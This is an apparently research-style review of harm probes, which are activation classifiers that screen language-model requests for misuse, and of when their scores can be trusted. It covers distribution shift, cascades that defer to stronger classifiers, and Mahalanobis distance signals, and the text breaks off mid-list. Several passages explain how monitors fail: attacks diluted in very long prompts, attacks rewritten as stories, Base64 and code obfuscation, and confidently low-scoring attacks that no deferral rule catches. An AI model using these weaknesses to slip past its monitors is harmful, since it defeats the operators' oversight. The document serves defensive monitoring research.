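# Detecting when a harm probe's score should not be trusted because the input is unlike its training data

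## Harm probes and how their scores fail on live traffic

A harm probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate whether a request seeks help with something harmful. Companies that run language models use such probes to screen for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. A probe is usually accurate on requests that resemble its training examples, but it can be badly wrong on others, and the score alone does not reveal the error. Researchers have therefore proposed trust signals, which are numbers that a monitoring system can compute without knowing the correct answer. They are meant to indicate when to act on the probe's score and when to pass the request to a slower, stronger classifier or to a person.

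Probes appeal to developers because they reuse numbers the monitored model has already computed, so they cost almost nothing to run. The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate language model that judges whether a conversation is safe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every exchange with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost. Google drew on the paper's findings when it deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, its main language model.

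### From activations to a decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of activations for every token, with 4,096 numbers in a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B. To get a single vector x for a whole request, developers commonly take the last token's activations at one layer, or average the activations over all the tokens. The last token is a reasonable choice because its activations depend on all the tokens before it.

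To train a probe, developers collect requests with known labels (y = 1 for harmful, y = 0 for harmless), run them through the language model and record x for each. The language model itself does not change. A linear probe then has the form

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, the sum over all examples of −[y·log(score) + (1 − y)·log(1 − score)]. This loss punishes confident mistakes: a harmful example adds about 0.1 if it scores 0.9, and about 4.6 if it scores 0.01.

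A threshold turns the score into a decision. If w·x + b is 2, the score is 0.88, which triggers a flag at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Developers also use labelled data to choose the threshold. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) set it at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 harmful requests, so that about 95% of similar requests would exceed it. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Either way, the threshold suits live traffic only if live scores are distributed much like the scores in the labelled data.

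The score does not indicate whether an input is unlike the training data, because the formula depends on x only through the number w·x. Moving x any distance at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, so a request whose activations lie far from every training example can still score 0.02 or 0.98. Signals such as Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x lies from the training activations relative to their spread, use the parts of the vector that the score discards.

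### What changes between the training set and live traffic

Alpaca and Dolly, two common sources of harmless training examples, are collections of single instructions in English. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen et al., 2025) compares them with 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots shared publicly. Alpaca conversations have one turn, with an average user message of 20 tokens. The shared conversations average 4.6 turns and 135 tokens per user message, vary enormously in length, and span 95 languages, with 62% of conversations in English and 18% in Japanese. People choose what to share, so private traffic may differ from these conversations too. In WildChat, an earlier collection of ChatGPT logs, user messages average about 2,000 tokens.

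Live traffic also varies in format and topic. An agent reads emails, code and the output of software tools, any of which can contain an attacker's instructions. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another. They found that probes trained on short prompts transfer badly to very long ones. Harm is also much rarer in live use than in training sets, which are often about half harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the user turns in ShareChat, and that figure includes many kinds of toxic content besides misuse.

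All of these are changes in which inputs arrive. Statisticians call such a change covariate shift when the relation between input and correct label stays the same. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is as harmful in Japanese as in English, even though the training set held no Japanese. Concept shift is a change in the relation itself. Suppose nearly every training request about malware was harmful, and a security company then adopts the model. Similar activations now come mostly from people defending their own networks. Schwarz writes the correct label as a function of the request's text, the user's intent and the context, including whether the user has authorisation. Intent and authorisation can lie wholly outside the text, so two people can send the same words, produce the same activations and deserve different answers, and no measurement of x can detect the resulting error.

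Covariate shift can cause errors even when the definition of harm stays the same, because training fits w only to the kinds of inputs in the training set. If all the harmful training requests begin with "How to" and none of the harmless ones do, the phrasing separates the classes as well as the content does, and minimizing the loss does not favor content over phrasing.

### "False Sense of Security"

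In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how far probes rely on such coincidences. They used seven sets of harmful prompts and four of harmless ones, with at most 500 prompts from each, and Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their main probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that, like a linear probe, sorted activations into two classes. Its input was the last token's activations at the last layer.

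When training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, accuracy exceeded 98% in every case. Probes were then trained on Alpaca plus one harmful set, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested on three sets not used in training: Dolly, which is entirely harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are entirely harmful. Accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench therefore equals recall, the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags.

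| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar test prompts | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

The probes fail mostly by missing harm. Across all seven models, recall on HarmBench ranged from 0% to 30.5%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. False alarms on Dolly were less common, at 5% to 21%, but still too common for a real service.

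Three further experiments investigated the cause. The first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same data. They scored between 84% and 100% on familiar prompts, mostly above 95%. These scores show that the test on familiar prompts is easy, though they do not prove that the probes rely on the same words.

In a second, more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe that responded to harm should not flag these rewrites, but accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original prompts to between 8% and 37% on the rewrites, so the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them.

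GPT-4o next paraphrased the cleaned prompts to remove their instructional phrasing. Accuracy rose again, from 20.6% to 96.0% for the Llama probe on AdvBench, and to at least 82.7% in every case reported. All the paraphrased prompts were harmless, so a probe that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that the probes are good, but it does show that rephrasing harmless prompts was enough to switch the flag on and off. On XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming vocabulary such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes had false positive rates of 40% to 80%. The paper concluded that the probes had learned instructional patterns and trigger words.

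Changing the probe did not help much. Activations from the first, middle and last layers all gave poor results on unseen data. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on the cleaned prompts. Yet the same language models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in four of the original datasets when asked whether a prompt was harmful. The models can evidently make the distinction when prompted, so the failure lies in what the probes extract.

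### How general the failure is

Even probes trained on many datasets do worse on one they have not seen. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time for testing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 with the dataset held out, and the drop across four models ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Recall was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, well above what Wang and colleagues found for the same model. The set-ups differ in several ways, but broad training data very probably accounts for much of the improvement. The probe still missed more than half of HarmBench, and it flagged 17% of a set of ordinary business emails.

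*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) reports a similar decline for the best single-layer probe, from an average of 0.941 to 0.842 over seven held-out benchmarks. On ToxicChat, which consists of real user messages, the probe reached only 0.751. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) recovered some of the loss on unseen datasets, up to about 4 points, by appending a short instruction asking the model to classify the request and reading the activations after it. The gain was nearly the same when the instruction offered the meaningless labels A and B, so it did not come from attack vocabulary in the instruction.

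Evidence about trigger words is less uniform. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes which score text as it streams in often misflag harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms. In *The Illusion of Intent*, AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. A probe with no information left would score 0.5, so a value near zero means that the probe now ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones. Schwarz found false positive rates of at most 1.2% on XSTest, where Wang and colleagues had found at least 40%. Schwarz used a different probe and threshold, and sensitivity to alarming words depends on such choices.

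Schwarz built 450 pairs of requests in which both requests had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. Five probes that had scored between 0.996 and 0.999 AUROC on ordinary test data fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the 70 pairs of the main test. At their original thresholds, they flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Classifiers trained directly on such pairs reached 0.980 to 0.995 on the three models tested, which shows that the activations did contain the distinction.

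### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong scores

These results mix two questions that a trust signal has to keep separate: whether the input is unfamiliar, meaning of a kind that the training examples do not represent, and whether the probe's decision on it is wrong. All four combinations occur. The examples below use a hypothetical probe trained on short English requests.

| | Decision right | Decision wrong |
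|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?" passes | "How do I kill a Python process?" triggers a flag |
| Unfamiliar input | A question about train times, in Japanese, four turns into a chat, passes | An order to steal files, hidden in an email the model is summarising, passes |

Probes are often right on unfamiliar inputs. In Fomin's experiment, the probe classified 99.6% of Dolly correctly with all of Dolly held out of training. The kind of input doesn't determine whether a probe will fail, because results also depend on the model. InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool output, was absent from training for every model, but recall on it was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

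A signal that measures unfamiliarity is less likely to catch a probe's errors on familiar inputs. When Wang and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions, the unseen datasets formed separate clusters, but the cleaned prompts lay among the harmful originals. Judging by that plot, a distance signal would catch the unseen datasets but miss the probe's false alarm on "How to make a bread", which would look familiar. The plot discards most of the information in the activations, so a better-chosen distance might catch more. Schwarz's harmless twins are probably familiar inputs too, though he matched them on topic and phrasing and did not measure their distance from the training data.

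### Measuring a trust signal

A signal can be graded on how well it detects unfamiliar inputs or on how well it detects the probe's errors, and the choice changes the result. AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher value than a random familiar one. AUROC for detecting errors is the chance that a random input the probe gets wrong has a higher value than a random input it gets right. The first is easier to compute because researchers know which dataset each input came from, whereas finding errors requires a correct label for every input. Moving the probe's threshold also changes which decisions are wrong, but not which inputs are unfamiliar.

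AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, including many that no service would use, whereas recall at a fixed false positive rate measures performance at one usable cut-off. For a harm probe, developers set the threshold so that it flags, say, 3% of harmless requests, then measure the share of harmful requests it catches. Sim and Park's single-layer probe, which had an AUROC of 0.941 on familiar benchmarks, caught only 56% at that setting. For a trust signal, developers set the threshold so that it flags the same share of the probe's correct decisions, then measure the share of the probe's errors it catches.

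The curve of error against coverage most closely matches how an operator would use a signal. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system decides without deferring. The operator defers the inputs with the highest signal values first, and the curve shows the error rate on the rest. A useful signal makes that rate fall quickly as coverage drops, while a random signal leaves it flat on average.

Eight invented requests show how far the measures can diverge. Higher values mean less trust.

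| Request | Input | Probe's decision | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unfamiliar | right | 9 | 6 |
| B | unfamiliar | wrong | 8 | 9 |
| C | unfamiliar | right | 7 | 4 |
| D | unfamiliar | right | 6 | 3 |
| E | familiar | right | 4 | 7 |
| F | familiar | right | 3 | 5 |
| G | familiar | wrong | 2 | 8 |
| H | familiar | right | 1 | 2 |

Signal 1 ranks every unfamiliar request above every familiar one, so its AUROC for unfamiliarity is 1.0. It correctly orders only six of the twelve possible pairs of a wrong and a right decision, so its AUROC for errors is 0.5. Signal 2 has an AUROC of 0.5 for unfamiliarity and 1.0 for errors. The probe is wrong on two of the eight requests, or 25%. Deferring the four requests that Signal 1 ranks highest reduces coverage to 50% and leaves one error among the remaining four, so the error rate is still 25%. With Signal 2, deferring only B and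 G reduces the error rate to zero at 75% coverage.

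## The view that the probe's own score shows when to defer

The simplest trust signal is the probe's own score. An operator can treat scores near 0 or 1 as clear and act on them, then send inputs that score near the threshold to a stronger classifier, an arrangement called a cascade. The signal requires no extra computation, reference set or second probe.

The argument is strongest when scores are calibrated, meaning that among all requests with a score of s, a fraction s are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the chance that the probe's decision is wrong is then the smaller of s and 1 − s, which is 45% for a score of 0.55 and 2% for a score of 0.98. Deferring the requests with scores nearest 0.5 therefore removes at least as many expected errors as any other score-based rule that defers the same number of requests. This also holds for an overconfident probe if dividing every w·x + b by the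 same constant would calibrate it, because the division doesn't change which requests are nearest 0.5.

Closeness to the threshold predicts a safety probe's errors in at least one setting. In *D^2-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which draft a whole reply at once and refine it over many steps. They applied a linear probe to the activations at every step and counted the steps at which its score, w·x + b, fell within a small margin of zero. F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 10 to 14 points lower on requests with at least one such step than on requests with none. The gap between requests with the fewest and the most such steps reached about 30 points. The language model's own uncertainty about which words to write predicted the probe's errors less well.

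### Deferring the scores nearest the median

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, paired a probe with a language model that judges the same conversations. Their probe detects "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. This target is broader than misuse, since it includes a patient's request for medical advice. The probe reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, and its training data consisted of synthetic conversations from GPT-4o. The cascade processes conversations in batches:

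1. The probe scores every conversation.
2. The system ranks the scores and selects the k% closest to the median. With k = 20, these run from the 40th to the 60th percentile.
3. A language model, either prompted or fine-tuned for the task, scores the selected conversations.
4. The final score for those conversations is the average of the two scores. All the others keep the probe's score.

The researchers chose the median over 0.5 because the probe was imperfectly calibrated, so the score at which it was most often wrong was not 0.5. An operator cannot find that score without labels, but can compute the median of recent scores. The researchers also tried forwarding the inputs with the highest or lowest scores, and using the larger of the two scores or the language model's score alone instead of averaging them. Forwarding inputs with scores near the median and averaging the two scores gave the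 most consistent results.

On six test sets that differed from the synthetic training data, the probe's average AUROC exceeded 0.91. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. The cascade outperformed both the probe alone and the language model alone for every language model except the most compute-intensive, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. For example, using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of the conversations and the probe on the rest worked as well as using the Llama model on all of them. Even a one-billion-parameter model that was less accurate than the probe improved the combined result. Some of the benefit therefore comes from averaging two classifiers that make different mistakes, not only from choosing the right conversations to forward.

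Forwarding the requests that score closest to the median makes sense only when the two classes are of similar size. McKenzie and colleagues balanced each test set so that half the conversations were high-stakes, which puts a good probe's median score near the boundary between the classes. They also discarded conversations that GPT-4o found ambiguous. If only 10 of 1,000 live requests are harmful and the probe ranks all 10 among its top 50, forwarding the middle 20% sends the requests ranked 401st to 600th to the language model. All of those are harmless, and the close calls near the top are not forwarded.

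*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to four of the same datasets, using probes on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. It describes two failures in batches of 128 conversations, where the system could forward 20% of each batch to a stronger model. In the first, the probe correctly gave a radiology report on a wrist a score of 0.051. This score was the 24th closest to the median, so the report was forwarded, and the stronger model wrongly called it high-stakes with near certainty. In the second, the probe wrongly gave a score near 0 to a conversation in which a user wanted to damage someone's car. That conversation ranked 100th, so it was not forwarded and the error was not corrected. A router trained to predict when the second opinion would help raised AUROC by 4 points at a 35% budget, though it had been trained on examples from the same four datasets.

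### Deferring the scores between two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues used two fixed thresholds, so their system can handle each request as it arrives. The probe screens prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyber misuse. A prompt passes if its score is at or below the lower threshold and is flagged if its score is at or above the upper one. Anything in between goes to a prompted language model, whose classification replaces the probe's.

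The procedure for choosing the thresholds starts by deferring every prompt. It then returns prompts to the probe from both ends of the ranking, treating the lowest scores as harmless and the highest as harmful. At each step it returns prompts from whichever end adds less error per language-model call avoided. The band of scores still deferred can be asymmetric, which suits an error measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic more than missed attacks.

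All nine test sets differ from the training and validation data. Four contain harmless prompts: ordinary coding requests, security questions that resemble attacks, long conversations about security, and coding requests buried in very large amounts of code. The other five contain short attacks, long attacks, attacks spread over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. Training included no long prompts, jailbreaks or rewritten attacks.

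| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Probe chosen for the cascade | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The long-context failures show how a probe can miss an attack without its score becoming borderline. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If w·x + b is −3 on ordinary code and +10 on the 200 tokens of a harmful request, averaging over 900,000 tokens moves the result only from −3 to −2.997, and the score stays below 0.05. Deferral would not catch this attack unless the range of scores that trigger it also included those of ordinary code.

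Redesigning the probe removed most of these misses. The new probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so surrounding code no longer dilutes the score of a short harmful passage. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced the misses further, to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The cascade experiments started from the redesigned probe, so they do not show that deferral can correct a failure of this size.

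With that probe, the cascade reached its lowest error when it deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives the share as about 3%. This error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. That saving probably comes from a setting that defers fewer prompts, since sending 8% of prompts of average length to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers drew the curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes the best setting look better than it is.

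Deferring more prompts than at the best setting increased the error. By the team's weighted measure, the probe was therefore more accurate than Flash on the prompts with the most extreme scores, even though every test set differed from the training data. This favours using the score to decide when to defer.

### Escalating suspicious scores

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule, used by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Anthropic's system screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout an exchange, including while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score exceeds a single threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two results before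 the sigmoid, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

The probe escalates exchanges that look harmful, whether or not its score is borderline. Even an exchange that scores 0.99 is checked again, so confident false alarms can be corrected, whereas the Gemini cascade flags anything above its upper threshold without a further check. The threshold for escalation can also be low, because a mistaken escalation uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal. Since harm is rare, the harmful requests should be near the top of the ranking, and a rule that selects the highest scores is more likely to include them than a rule based on the median.

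Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on live traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The full system needed about 40 times less computation than running a single large classifier on everything. Human attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against it, compared with two in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier. These counts are too small to rank the two systems, but using less computation did not visibly weaken the defence.

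Under weighted averaging, a very confident probe score can override a fairly confident classifier score. Suppose the system refuses when the combined value is above 0, and the probe's value is 6, which corresponds to a score of 0.998. The probe then contributes 3.3 to the combined value, which falls below 0 only if the classifier's value is below −7.3, equivalent to a score of 0.0007. Replacing the probe's score, as the Gemini cascade does, avoids this problem but discards any information the probe adds. On the attackers' exchanges, the probe's ranking agreed less with the small external classifier's ranking than two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, which suggests that the probe adds information of its own.

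### Confidence far from the training data

The main objection is that a score can look clear whether or not the probe has learned anything about the input. For example, a probe might read only two activations, with w = (4, 0) and b = −2, and have been trained only on examples whose second activation was near 0.

| Input | Activations | w·x + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | (0, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
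| Borderline request | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Strange request | (0, 10) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Strange request, further along w | (3, 10) | 10 | 0.99995 |
| Strange request, further against w | (−3, 10) | −14 | 0.0000008 |

The ordinary request and the first strange one have the same score, although distance from the training examples would separate them. Moving the strange request along w, in either direction, eventually makes the probe more confident. An operator who defers on scores between 0.2 and 0.8 will defer only on the narrow strip of inputs whose first activation lies between about 0.15 and 0.85. Unfamiliar inputs that scatter widely along the first axis will mostly land outside this strip, so the probe's decision on them will stand.

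Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a general version of this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network, a common type of neural network, divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function within each. If an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters one region and stays there. The gaps between the outputs for different classes then grow in proportion to α, so the confidence in one class tends to 1. This happens for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network's weights. A linear probe is the simplest case, with one region. Rescaling the scores does not solve the problem, nor does rejecting low-confidence inputs, because the confidence on these inputs is high.

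*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that, under similar conditions, common measures of uncertainty settle at a fixed level as an input is moved away from the training data by increasing a single feature. A good detector of unfamiliar inputs would instead keep giving higher values as the input moved further away. The result also covers measures that combine the predictions of several networks.

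Both theorems describe the limit as inputs move arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues note that theirs does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded, and a language model's activations do not grow without limit either. The theorems therefore show that confidence is not guaranteed to fall on unfamiliar inputs, but they do not show how often a probe will be confidently wrong on real traffic.

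Experiments on other classifiers suggest that the problem appears well before the limit. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied classifiers that defer when their confidence is low. They compared each one with an ideal that has the same overall accuracy but defers every input it would get wrong before any it would get right. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, for instance, the ideal makes no errors when it decides 90% of inputs. They tested the classifiers on a distorted synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, on increasingly corrupted photographs, and on tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital not in the training data. As the shift from the training data grew, accuracy at a given deferral rate fell further below the ideal, and the classifiers were confidently wrong more often.

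Part of that decline is arithmetic, because the gap from ideal deferral tends to widen as errors become more common. Deferring at random falls at most 1 point short of the ideal for a classifier that is 99% accurate, but up to 30 points short for one that is 70% accurate. Also, none of these classifiers was a probe. Even so, the pattern suggests that a deferral band set on familiar data may not catch the same share of errors on unfamiliar data.

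Recalibration offers little help. Rabanser and Papernot found that dividing a classifier's outputs by a constant made its stated confidence more accurate on familiar photographs but left the gap largely unchanged. For a probe with two classes, the division cannot change the order in which requests are deferred. In the argument for cascades, this is why an overconfident probe can still work, but it is also why recalibration cannot help a probe whose confident answers are wrong.

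### How far tests on shifted data answer the objection

Supporters of cascades can reply that the systems above worked on data unlike their training sets. McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic conversations and tested mostly on real ones, and two of their six test sets were not used in development. Kramár and colleagues built a distribution shift into all nine of their test sets. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system on live traffic and against people trying to defeat it. If scores became meaningless as soon as inputs were unfamiliar, the cascades would not have done so well in these tests.

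This is a good answer to the claim that scores are useless under shift. Many of a probe's errors on moderately unfamiliar inputs evidently have middling or suspicious scores, and a rule that catches them with little compute is worth having. But average performance can improve while the probe still makes many confident errors. The probe chosen for the Gemini cascade missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, and deferral can catch only the misses that score between the two thresholds. Even if all the rewritten attacks went to Flash, Flash would still miss about a fifth of them.

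None of the three designs defers a harmful request with a confidently low score, because that score is far from the median, below the lower threshold, or below the single threshold for escalation, depending on the design. This error matters most for misuse, and the failures on HarmBench and on long prompts show that probes can miss most of an unfamiliar set of attacks. The two designs that defer uncertain scores also leave confident false alarms uncorrected. No cascade can correct an error that the stronger classifier shares, and the radiology report shows that deferral can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

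Widening the band or lowering the threshold catches some low-scoring attacks but also defers more inputs. Neither change can separate an attack from ordinary traffic with the same score. In the two-activation example, any rule based only on the score that defers the strange request at (0, 10) also defers the ordinary one at (0, 0), along with all other traffic that scores 0.12.

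## The view that distance from the training data shows it

Supporters of distance signals want operators to check each request twice, because distance can separate requests that a probe scores alike. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, phrase the checks as "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?" The system uses a probe or guard model for the first check and a detector of unfamiliar inputs for the second, and flags the request if either answer is no.

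The argument for the second check is that a classifier's output far from its training examples is an extrapolation, which may be right but has no evidence behind it. Developers cannot foresee every way extrapolation will go wrong, but they can measure how far an input lies from the training examples without having any examples of the failures. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with LlamaGuard-8B, a well-known guard model. It blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but 20% when the researchers hid the same prompts in computer code and 12% when they encoded them in Base64, which turns text into strings such as "aG93IHRv". Such strings are easy to recognise as unlike ordinary English, even without examples of attacks.

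Mahalanobis distance is also a sensible measure far from the training data, unlike a classifier's confidence. If an input's deviation from the training mean grows tenfold, so does its Mahalanobis distance.

### From a fitted Gaussian to a distance

Mahalanobis distance comes from a simple model of familiar activations, the multivariate Gaussian, which extends the bell curve to many dimensions. The operator first chooses a reference set, the examples that define what counts as familiar, and runs them through the language model. From the resulting vectors the operator computes a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries record how pairs of activations vary together. For vectors of d activations, the fitted density is

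p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. Only the last factor depends on x. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −2 gives

−2 log p(x) = D(x)² + constant, with D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

D(x) is the Mahalanobis distance. Since the constant is the same for every input, ranking requests from nearest to farthest also ranks them from most to least probable under the fitted Gaussian. The factor Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. When the activations vary independently, D² is the sum of each activation's squared deviation divided by its variance. The same expression appears in the variance of a Bayesian linear classifier's output, which connects distance to disagreement among probes.

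In the running example of a probe that reads two activations, suppose the benign training requests have mean (0, 0) and the harmful ones have mean (1, 0). Both groups have variance 0.25 in the first activation and 1 in the second.

| Input | Activations | Probe's score | Distance from benign mean | Distance from harmful mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | (0, 0) | 0.12 | 0 | 2 |
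| Typical harmful request | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| Strange request | (0, 10) | 0.12 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Strange request, further along w | (3, 10) | 0.99995 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The harmful centre is 1 unit from the benign mean, and benign requests have a standard deviation of 0.5 along that axis, so its distance in standard deviations is 2. About 14% of benign requests have a larger distance than that, and practically none have a distance as large as 10.

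The table also shows what the probe's score leaves out. The weights w = (4, 0) and b = −2 are the ones that two equally common Gaussian classes with this spread imply, and for them

w·x + b = ½ (D_benign² − D_harmful²)

The score is ½(0 − 4) = −2 for the ordinary request at (0, 0) and ½(100 − 104) = −2 for the strange one at (0, 10). The scores match because they depend only on the difference between the two squared distances. A distance signal such as the smaller of the two distances would separate the requests, since it is 0 for the ordinary one and 10 for the strange one.

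### Applying the formula to a language model

If familiar activations follow the fitted Gaussian, D² averages d, so with 4,096 activations a typical familiar request lies about 64 from the mean. Hardly any lie near the mean, although the density is highest there. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust The Typical* that 10,000 Alpaca prompts, each represented by 1,024 numbers, also formed a thin shell around their mean. A threshold that flags only large distances will therefore miss an input that is unusually close to the mean.

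Small irrelevant deviations across many directions also add up, and they can hide a large deviation in one. For familiar requests, D² has a standard deviation of about 91 when d is 4,096. If an input deviates by 5 standard deviations in one direction and is otherwise typical, that deviation adds only 25 to D², which is too little to stand out. If the operator keeps only 50 directions, including that one, the standard deviation of D² falls to 10, and the same deviation is much easier to see.

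*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in an image classifier. Unfamiliar photographs differed from familiar ones in the 120 directions where the training data varied most. The remaining directions contributed much of the total distance but did not separate the two groups. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a version of the distance that uses only the directions of greatest variance, called the top principal components.

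However, discarding the other directions can remove the signal. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, report that misbehaviour shows most clearly in directions where ordinary processing varies little. They examined changes between layers in language models, so the two findings do not strictly conflict, but neither supports a general rule about which directions to keep.

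Detection also depends on the layer where distance is measured. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, averaging the distances from several intermediate layers improved detection over using the last layer alone. Min and colleagues found preliminary evidence that different threats affect different layers. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, had their largest effect in early layers. Instructions hidden in documents affected the middle layers most, and backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training, mostly appeared in later layers. Their monitor therefore uses every layer.

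Feng and colleagues tried three ways to get one vector per request: using the last token's activations, averaging over all tokens, and taking the maximum over all tokens. They combined the distance computed from each vector with a guard model and measured recall on kinds of failure absent from the guard model's training data. Distance added 6 percentage points when it used the fine-tuned guard model's activations at the last token. It added less than 2 points with the average or the maximum, and less than 2 points with any of the three when the activations came from the original pretrained model. A harm probe reads a model that nobody has fine-tuned for the probe's task, so the smaller gains may better indicate how much distance would help a probe.

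Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, are more optimistic about unmodified models. They compared two detectors, a single Gaussian and a small diffusion model that measures the local shape of the data, across 59 combinations of model and task. Both detectors improved as the image and language models grew, and the gap between them became negligible. The language tests used Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters and involved a change of topic or text source, which is easier to see in activations than a change in a request's purpose.

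Estimating Σ is often the hardest step. For 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 200 examples determine only 199 directions. In the other 3,897 the estimated variance is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Researchers use several remedies:

- Barkley and colleagues add a small constant λ to every variance. With λ = 0.01, a deviation of 1 in a direction that the examples never explored adds 100 to D², so the choice of λ decides how much such directions count.
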